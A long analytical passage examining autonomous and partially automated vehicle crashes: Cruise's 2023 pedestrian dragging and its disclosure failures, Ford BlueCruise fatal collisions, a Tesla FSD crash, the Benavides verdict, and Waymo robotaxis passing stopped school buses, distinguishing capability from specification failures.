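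With correct inputs, the rule would have left it there. Exponent's findings imply the following outcomes for a robotaxi standing where this one stood:

| | Map labels the lane edge correctly | Map labels the lane edge wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| System registers a frontal collision | Emergency stop; the car stays | Emergency stop; the car stays |
| System registers a side collision | The car is already in the outermost lane, so it should stay | The car pulls over, as it did on October 2 |

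The car would have stayed still if either input had been correct, so each error was a but-for cause of the movement. Exponent nevertheless called the misclassification of the impact as a side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. This ranking has some basis, because a correct reading of the impact would have kept the car still on any street, whereas a correct map would have done so only because the car was in the outermost lane.

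### Whether the rule was wrong

The rule makes sense for minor collisions. If another car scrapes a robotaxi's door, the robotaxi should usually clear the lane, because stopping there can cause a second crash or block a fire engine. San Francisco officials had complained about stalled robotaxis for months. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of these complaints, but that reason does not appear in Exponent's report.

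Cruise had partly allowed for uncertainty about whether the car had hit a person. Its system treated any object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, even if it could not identify the object. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable "pedestrian" label had not contributed to the pullover. But Exponent describes no similar precaution for uncertainty about the person's location. The system relied on the last tracked position of someone its lidar could barely detect, when a mistake could cause serious harm.

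Pulling away can cause the same harm even when a car correctly identifies a side collision, because a cyclist who hits the side of a car can fall in front of its rear wheels. Koopman calls moving the car after any impact that might involve a pedestrian a "problematic strategy", and argues that the car should first wait for a remote operator. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

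The car would not have had to wait long for a human check. It had already begun to request remote assistance, and operators in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, while the pullover was under way. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. It is less certain that they would have kept the car still. Cruise's staff first rated the crash as minor, based on what remote assistance had told them, so a human check could also have failed. Requiring the car to stay still until someone had confirmed that nobody was trapped would have been safer than requiring only an operator's permission.

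The movement was therefore a capability failure under Cruise's rule, because the system was supposed to stay still after a frontal collision and did not recognise one. It was also a specification failure, because the rule let the car move without knowing where the person it had hit was. The specification failure matters more for preventing a repeat. Better tracking and a corrected map would have dealt with this crash, but a stricter rule would also protect people when the tracking or the map is wrong in some other way.

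### Three accounts of the cause

Exponent treated the pullover mainly as a perception problem. It found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, and attributed the pullover to the system mistakenly identifying a side collision because of inaccurate tracking. It attributed the first impact to the Nissan and listed the robotaxi's failure to anticipate that the woman might enter its lane as a contributing factor. These findings explain well how the system arrived at its response. But Exponent took the choice of responses as given, and its scope excluded a review of Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology.

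Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed in November as recall 23E-086, covered all 950 of the company's driverless systems. It located the defect in the collision detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when that was "not the desired post-collision response". This could mean that the subsystem failed to carry out its rule for responding to a collision, or that Cruise had reconsidered what the car should do and the rule itself was wrong. The report attributes the October 2 pullover to an inaccurate classification of the impact, which favours the first reading, and does not mention the map.

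Cruise's earlier explanation favours the second. The morning after the crash, its staff prepared answers for a meeting with NHTSA. One stated, "We have not identified a fault in AV response", and another said that the "design response" to a minor collision was a pullover. A month later, the company recalled its whole driverless fleet over the same behaviour. It told NHTSA that a software update would have kept the car stationary on October 2, but did not say whether the update helped the car detect impacts or changed what it did after them.

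In the recall, Cruise also estimated that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance was about 40 percent if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5 percent if it was one per 100 million. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it makes a rate as low as one per 100 million miles less plausible. The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case".

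Koopman begins his causal account earlier, when the woman was still crossing in front of the robotaxi. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. That prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. Koopman argues that speeding up apparently violated California's vehicle code, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. The text he quotes also allows "any other action" necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so a violation is less clear than he suggests. His practical point, that a slower car might have avoided her altogether, does not depend on whether the car broke the law.

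Koopman also criticises the lack of provision for a collision between other road users. Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that nobody had required the software to handle it. Koopman considers it quite foreseeable that a car might knock a pedestrian into the next lane. He says the system in effect forgot the woman once it lost track of her. He also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. In his view, Exponent's finding that nothing had broken shows why developers must look for functional insufficiencies, the weaknesses covered by ISO 21448, as well as faults.

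Koopman's account covers more of what Cruise could have changed, but the evidence for it is less direct. Exponent could match the car's mistaken detection of a side collision to recorded data, but nobody has published a replay showing what would have happened if the car had approached the crosswalk more slowly, or how often a more cautious car would brake unnecessarily for pedestrians. Exponent's account is narrower, and its standard of comparison keeps changing. Koopman notes that Exponent excuses the first impact because a human could not have reacted fast enough, even though, by its own figures, a computer could have.

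### What a company-commissioned analysis can show

Exponent's staff had access that an outsider would not have had. They inspected the car, reviewed the recorded data frame by frame and questioned Cruise's engineers. But they relied on information from Cruise that they could not guarantee was accurate or complete, and they lacked the time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software's design. Cruise announced that the causes Exponent identified were consistent with its own internal analysis. This supports Exponent's findings less than an independent analysis would, because Exponent had read Cruise's analysis and worked from the same data.

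The redactions make the specification particularly hard to judge. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published the deceleration and jerk limits that governed Uber's emergency braking. Cruise withheld the comparable details as confidential business information. The public copy of Exponent's report omits the tables from its description of the collision protocol and most of its detailed analysis of how the system responded after the impact. Exponent also reviewed Cruise's documents on where a car was allowed to pull over and why, but the public cannot see its findings. Readers can learn which input was wrong, but not how Cruise justified a rule that depended so heavily on it.

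Independent analysis cannot make up for the redactions, because outsiders have no way to check what they conceal. Koopman worked from the same public reports and had to assume that the hidden passages did not contradict the visible ones. He advises readers to assume that Cruise's consultants presented the facts as favourably to the company as they could. That may be unfair to Exponent, whose report includes several damaging details, such as the legs visible on camera and the moment when braking would still have worked.

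### What the regulators saw

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on October 3. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging in those meetings and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept NHTSA and the California DMV from seeing the whole video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The DMV maintained that the footage Cruise showed at the meeting ended at the car's first stop. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its first two written crash reports to the agency omitted the dragging.

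The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because of how the car had behaved and because the company had not disclosed the pullover. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

Federal prosecutors later obtained an admission from Cruise that seems to conflict with that conclusion. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. The two findings do not flatly contradict each other, because the charge concerned the written report and Quinn Emanuel had focused largely on the briefings, but the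 more favourable view came from the company's own lawyers. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets set conditions, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and introduce a safety compliance programme.

NHTSA had already penalised the company for incomplete reporting. Chapman (2024), in *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, reported in September that Cruise would pay $1.5 million. Cruise also disclosed in the consent order that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add missing details about what the ADS had done. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported a separate $112,500 settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman cites a reported settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the injured woman.

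Vogt left, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce. The company had ceased business operations by the time NHTSA closed its defect investigation on January 14, 2025.

NHTSA had opened that investigation to determine whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency analysed 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, although the car had tried to avoid the person each time. NHTSA closed the case because the recall addressed what the cars did after a collision and none of the cars were still on the road. It made no finding on whether they had been cautious enough beforehand.

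## Crashes in which a human driver was supposed to supervise, 2024 to 2026

The cars in Tempe and San Francisco belonged to companies that were trying to build cars that need no driver. Far more cars have partial automation (Level 2), which steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. By the 2023 model year, more than half of new cars from nine large manufacturers could do this, according to a study cited in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

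The specification of a Level 2 system leaves some hazards for the driver to recognise, much as Uber left jaywalkers to its operator in Tempe. When such a car hits something it failed to detect, its maker can argue that detecting it was the driver's job. Investigators then have to ask whether the design gave drivers a job they were likely to do.

The NTSB's report covers two crashes in 2024, each involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise. BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. On certain mapped highways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph while a camera on the steering column checks that they are watching the road.

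On the night of February 24, one of the Fords hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda had stopped, but its driver was heavily intoxicated. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station.

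Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., the second Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both of them died. The NTSB estimated that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. Newsday reported in March 2026 that she was awaiting trial on a charge of DUI homicide.

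In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

### A sensing limit or a design choice

Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it ignored any stationary vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. At long range, the software can mistake a sign or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and Ford worried that cars would brake suddenly for no reason. The owner's manual did not mention this cutoff, so Ford was relying on drivers to respond to these stopped vehicles without clearly telling them so.

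Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cutoff, but it would brake only if the combined camera and radar data reached a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The camera had detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection came from radar alone. The forward collision warning, which required less certainty, began to activate in the last 0.2 seconds.

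Sensing was the more immediate problem in Philadelphia. Even without the 65 mph cutoff, the cruise control would have had nothing to react to until 0.4 seconds before impact. If the Ford had then braked instantly at 1 g, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 62 mph. Another car had swerved around the Elantra shortly before and may have hidden it from the Ford's sensors, but the recording starts too late to show when it swerved.

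In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were still flashing afterwards. The surviving data would look the same whether the sensors detected the Honda and the cruise control ignored it, as designed, or the sensors never detected it.

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it when traveling at high speed at night. It still allowed hands-free driving at 80 mph at night. The failure to detect the Elantra was a capability failure in perception. Allowing speeds at which the car could not be relied on to brake for a stopped vehicle was a specification decision, and it was safe only if the driver was watching the road.

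Ford had faced no outside requirement to do better. The Mach-E performed well in the safety tests of the time, but none of the tests with a stationary car went above about 50 mph. A new federal standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph began braking at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. It cited research estimating the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1 percent at 39 mph.

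### What counted as paying attention

BlueCruise warned drivers after they looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A glance back of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, when he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2.

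The monitor did what Ford had designed it to do, so this was a specification failure. At this speed, the car covers about 167 metres in five seconds. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, expects a warning after three seconds. For its top ratings, the monitor must also detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

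A stricter rule might not have prevented the crash. BlueCruise alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, and he was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second alert. The NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. This seems too high, because it counts the whole glance that set off the first alert, and most of that glance came before those 30 seconds. The recorded alerts and glances support a minimum of about 10 seconds, which is still a third of the time.

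In Philadelphia, the monitor failed differently. It recorded that the driver had looked at the road for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. Investigators then seated someone in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windshield. Its camera pointed at the driver's face and could not capture what lay between the wheel and the windshield. This was a capability failure, although a requirement to detect phones might have led Ford to put a camera somewhere else.

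### What the NTSB found and recommended

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed two contributing factors, the Honda's position in the lane and the inability of the Ford's systems "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead." That wording does not specify whether detection or the design of the response was to blame.

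In Philadelphia, the probable cause was again the driver's failure to respond, because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was likely using her phone. The NTSB also cited her overreliance on and misuse of the automation. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed assistance with BlueCruise. The NTSB did not list the failure to detect the Elantra as a contributing factor, even though the evidence for it is better than in San Antonio. It may have left this out because it thought the collision systems would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

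The speed assistance feature could tie the cruise control to the posted limit, but it was optional and let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph above that limit. The Ford's map still listed the limit as 55 mph, so if the feature had relied on the map, it would have allowed 75 mph, and the crash could have happened at the same speed. The maximum would have been 65 mph if the camera had read the work zone signs. Nobody knows whether the feature was on, because the car did not record it.

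Two of the six new recommendations went to Ford. The NTSB asked the company to make its driver monitors detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones held in the line of sight, and to time alerts so that drivers look away for less time. It also asked Ford to require emergency braking and tighter speed limits whenever BlueCruise is on. Drivers of these Fords could switch emergency braking off and keep using BlueCruise, although neither driver who crashed had done so. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what a system can do. It asked NHTSA to set requirements for monitoring drivers, recording data about the automation, and notifying manufacturers of crashes.

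The last two recommendations reflect how little Ford and the police knew at first. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on. Such gaps also distort NHTSA's crash statistics. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of reported Level 2 incidents, but its cars automatically send it data that reveal crashes, while Ford had not designed its data collection to detect them.

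Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was mostly about how Ford had designed the system. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA has been separately investigating BlueCruise's limitations since 2025.

### The accelerator in Katy

Recorded data contradicted the accounts of both Ford drivers. The man in San Antonio told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and the woman in Philadelphia estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph. In Katy, Texas, data from a Tesla changed the apparent explanation of a crash.

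On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight past the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The software was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's Level 2 system. If the driver was right, FSD drove into the house at more than twice the speed limit. Within days, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Elluswamy as saying that the pedal was still down after the crash.

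The NTSB's preliminary report of July 15, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supported Tesla's version. Data from the car indicated that the driver had engaged FSD, as he said, but then overrode its control of the car's speed by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. Covering Katy reported that prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1.

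The pedal reading is stronger evidence than the gaze record from Philadelphia. A sensor measures pedal position directly, whereas a driver monitor infers attention from an image of a face. In Philadelphia, relying on that inference would have cleared a driver who was probably looking at her phone. But pedal data cannot show why someone pressed the accelerator, including whether they mistook it for the brake. They also cannot show whether a car's specification should allow a driver to accelerate fully towards a house at the end of a 30 mph street. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

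### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns whether FSD alerts drivers when they need to take over. FSD relies entirely on cameras, which work poorly in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

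NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) places the alleged defect in the software meant to notice when the cameras see badly, rather than in the cameras themselves. It says this software fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

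The evidence so far does not show whether the software was unable to recognise poor visibility or Tesla had set it to tolerate too much. NHTSA asked Tesla for data that could help settle this in a letter dated July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It requested the alert thresholds, the numbers of missed and false detections, and any trade-offs Tesla had observed when it reduced false alarms. It would be a capability failure if the software missed dense fog at every reasonable threshold, and a specification failure if it recognised the fog but Tesla had set the threshold too high. NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

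In the letter, NHTSA also quotes Tesla's publicity, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether such statements imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes them has less reason to take over in fog. NHTSA had not determined whether the system was defective when it sent the letter, and Tesla's answers were due on August 12.

### Fault by percentage

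A jury in a damages case can divide responsibility by percentage, which neither the NTSB nor NHTSA does. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, and bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Claims Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

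These percentages reflect the jury's judgment of blame, not how much each party caused the crash. If an attentive driver would have stopped and a better system would also have stopped, each failure was a but-for cause of the whole harm, which cannot be physically split into 67 and 33 percent. The percentages also do not identify which part of Autopilot Tesla should change, as a finding about a detector or a speed limit would.

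They also did not determine most of what Tesla owes. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the total verdict as $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Adding a third of the remaining $129 million brings the amount Tesla owes to about $243 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the judge told jurors considering punitive damages to weigh how much Tesla had known about the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how wealthy the company was.

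Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in August 2026. In July, Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, and stressed that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to the verdict as a whole, arguing that it would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court accepts that argument, carmakers will have less reason to worry about jury verdicts when they decide how much to leave to the driver.

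## Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly passed such buses in Atlanta, Georgia, and Austin, Texas. Many slowed or stopped first and then drove on. The cars hit nobody, and they had no driver on board, so investigators could not ask whether a driver had been paying attention. Waymo identified a cause and fixed it within two months of the first known event, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

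### A rule against being in the way

Waymo explained the mechanism in the recall report it submitted to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The explanation is therefore the company's, not a finding by the agency.

Two of the car's requirements conflicted. It had to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and it had to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. A robotaxi that waits for a school bus may be blocking that bus, or a city bus behind the robotaxi. The requirement to avoid impeding buses is sensible on most streets, where a robotaxi that stops in front of a bus can delay dozens of people.

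The car correctly slowed or stopped for the school bus. Meanwhile, its software predicted what nearby vehicles would do and used those predictions to judge whether the car might be impeding one of them. If that vehicle was a priority vehicle, the software put moving out of its way ahead of waiting for the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Earlier versions of the software also had the rule against impeding, but it did not have this effect. According to Waymo, the trouble began with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was impeding a priority vehicle.

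This failure can be called both a prediction error and a wrong order of priorities. Both were but-for causes, because the car drove on only if the software determined that it was impeding a priority vehicle and also ranked clearing the way above waiting. The behaviour appeared only after Waymo changed the prediction method, and the ranking had done no visible harm before then. However, the car should have waited even if it was in the way, and if the software had ranked waiting first, the new predictions would have made no difference at a school bus.

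The ranking explains more of the possible cases, though. If a city bus pulls up behind a robotaxi waiting for a school bus, the robotaxi is holding up the city bus, and a perfect predictor would predict this correctly. But the law still requires both to wait, so only the ranking is wrong. Prediction is more plausibly at fault when the vehicle supposedly held up is the school bus itself, because a bus loading children does not need to move. Waymo's filing covers both situations but does not show how often each occurred.

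Waymo's update corrected the ranking so that staying stopped for a school bus took precedence over keeping out of the way. This changed the specification, and it should work whether or not the predictions are right. Waymo also mentioned "other enhancements" to how the cars behave around school buses but did not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it also corrected the prediction method. It left the form's field for describing the cause blank.

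Under ISO 21448, the ranking was an insufficiency of specification. In the standard, a road condition activates such a weakness, but this one also required a change to another part of the software. Engineers who tested the August release only for improved prediction accuracy could have missed the problem.

The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* gave a broader explanation, that Waymo had tried to make its cars drive more assertively and they had adopted some dangerous human habits. Waymo's account is compatible with this, because a rule against impeding others makes a car move where a more cautious one would wait. But the rule predated the problem, and Waymo did not describe the August change as an attempt to make the cars more assertive.

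### From the August release to the recall

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds while the stop arm is out |
| September 25 | First of 12 citations that Waymo later links to the defect |
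| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE25013 |
| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix, a software change outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
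| December 10 | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |

By the time Waymo filed the recall, it had already updated every car, so the filing left it nothing further to repair.

A media report from Atlanta prompted NHTSA's evaluation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus on September 22. It stopped, drove around the front of the bus close to students who were getting off, and left along the other side, past the stop arm. Waymo's first known event has the same date, but Waymo described a car that slowed to 5 mph and wrote that its own monitoring had detected the event. The two descriptions may or may not refer to the same car.

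NHTSA also noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, before the August software release. Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, the safety record of the earlier software had not predicted how the cars would act around school buses. Waymo says the behaviour was new. The argument is strongest for rare situations like this one, because worse driving in them would hardly change the overall crash rate.

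Most of the documented cases come from Austin, where school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, Koopman points out, someone has to see the violation happen. On November 20, 2025, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove on while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets during the times when children get on and off buses, which would have meant a narrower operational design domain (ODD). Four days later, NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied and whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed its fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

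Even then, the defect may not have explained every citation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but CBS News reported that the company had received its 20th in Austin by December 1, so at least eight either had another cause or had not yet been matched to the defect. Riggs, a researcher quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, examined the 19 Austin cases and concluded that the cars were not entirely at fault in all of them. "Similar situations are being reported as if they were the same," Riggs said.

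It is harder to say when the fix first fell short. STN reported that the district counted five violations after Waymo sent it a letter on November 5, but Waymo did not finish updating the cars until November 17, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. The unfinished update cannot explain violations in the new year. By mid-January, the district's total had reached 24, according to STN's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and one of the latest incidents happened in a different way.

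### The question sent to Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a school bus that stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin on the morning of January 12, 2026. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

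The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus.

If the car moved because of that answer, the November repair could not have helped. The repair ranked the duty to wait above the rule against impeding, but the duty applies only when a school bus has its signals on. Once the software treated the signals as off, it would not apply the duty, however high it ranked.

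Remote assistance workers advise the car from elsewhere but do not steer it. Waymo has centres for them in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a separate US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. About 70 assistance workers are on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That ratio can work only if requests for help are rare or very short. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their workers intervene, and none disclosed it.

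The NTSB has published the question and the worker's answer, but not whether Waymo's system showed the worker live video or a still image, or from which cameras. A still image could have caught the strobing lights between flashes. The three cars that overtook the bus also drove between it and the robotaxi, and could have briefly blocked the view. The stop arms would have been harder to miss, because they were on the side of the bus that faced the robotaxi's half of the road and do not flicker.

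The NTSB also has not reported how long the worker had to answer or whether Waymo set a limit. According to techyes, the company told Markey that these exchanges "typically last only seconds" and that the signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US centres. That delay would hardly matter to someone judging a stationary bus, but a few seconds leave little time to look again.

The wording may also have contributed. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and "No" could answer either one. A worwho couldn't make out any lights might also have answered "No". It would help to know whether the worker could have replied "not sure", and whether they understood that the car might treat "No" as permission to go.

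NHTSA had already asked about these matters for the earlier incidents. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated December 3, demanded all video of remote assistance in each incident. It also asked what criteria the software or a remote worker may use to decide to pass a stopped bus, and how Waymo designs changes to the workers' interface.

### Whether it was human error

The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), two days after the preliminary report came out. The headline incorrectly presented human error as an NTSB finding, though the article acknowledged further down that the probable cause was still undetermined. A preliminary report sets out early facts, which investigators described in this case as "preliminary and subject to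 change".

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the passing cars had prompted the robotaxi's question, but did not call the incident human error. The NTSB gave only the order of events. By September 2026, it had published only preliminary facts on the case. Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

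The NTSB may well give human error a prominent place in its eventual findings. The worker answered wrongly, and a "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was. The NTSB also named a human's failure as the probable cause in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia.

The failure could also lie in the car's perception or its specification. If the car had recognised the bus's signals with confidence, the software would have had little reason to ask a remote worker about them. Failing to do so would be a capability failure, and School Bus Fleet reported that Waymo was running tests with the district's buses to better understand their lighting patterns. The specification could be at fault because Waymo could have required the car to stay stopped until its own sensors showed that the stop arms had retracted, whatever the worker said.

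With a rule like that, a robotaxi will eventually get stuck behind a parked bus with a faulty light, and somebody has to be able to release it. But a wrong release sends the car past children who are boarding, while waiting a little longer or asking a second worker only delays one car. Uber also relied on a person to make up for its software in Tempe, but its operator had to notice the hazard unprompted. The Novi worker only had to answer a question, which should be easier, but depended on what Waymo's system showed on the screen.

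All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. Waymo could reply that the advice was unlawful but not dangerous, because the car could still have braked for a child. It similarly wrote in the recall filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional as its cars drove past school buses. This reply would be weak, because a bus can hide a child from the sensors until it is too late to brake.

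### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and closed its earlier evaluation. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

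NHTSA said that a majority of the incidents it counted came after the software fix, but it kept the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The defective release had been in broad use for about two months before the fix, whereas almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Most incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if they had become much rarer.

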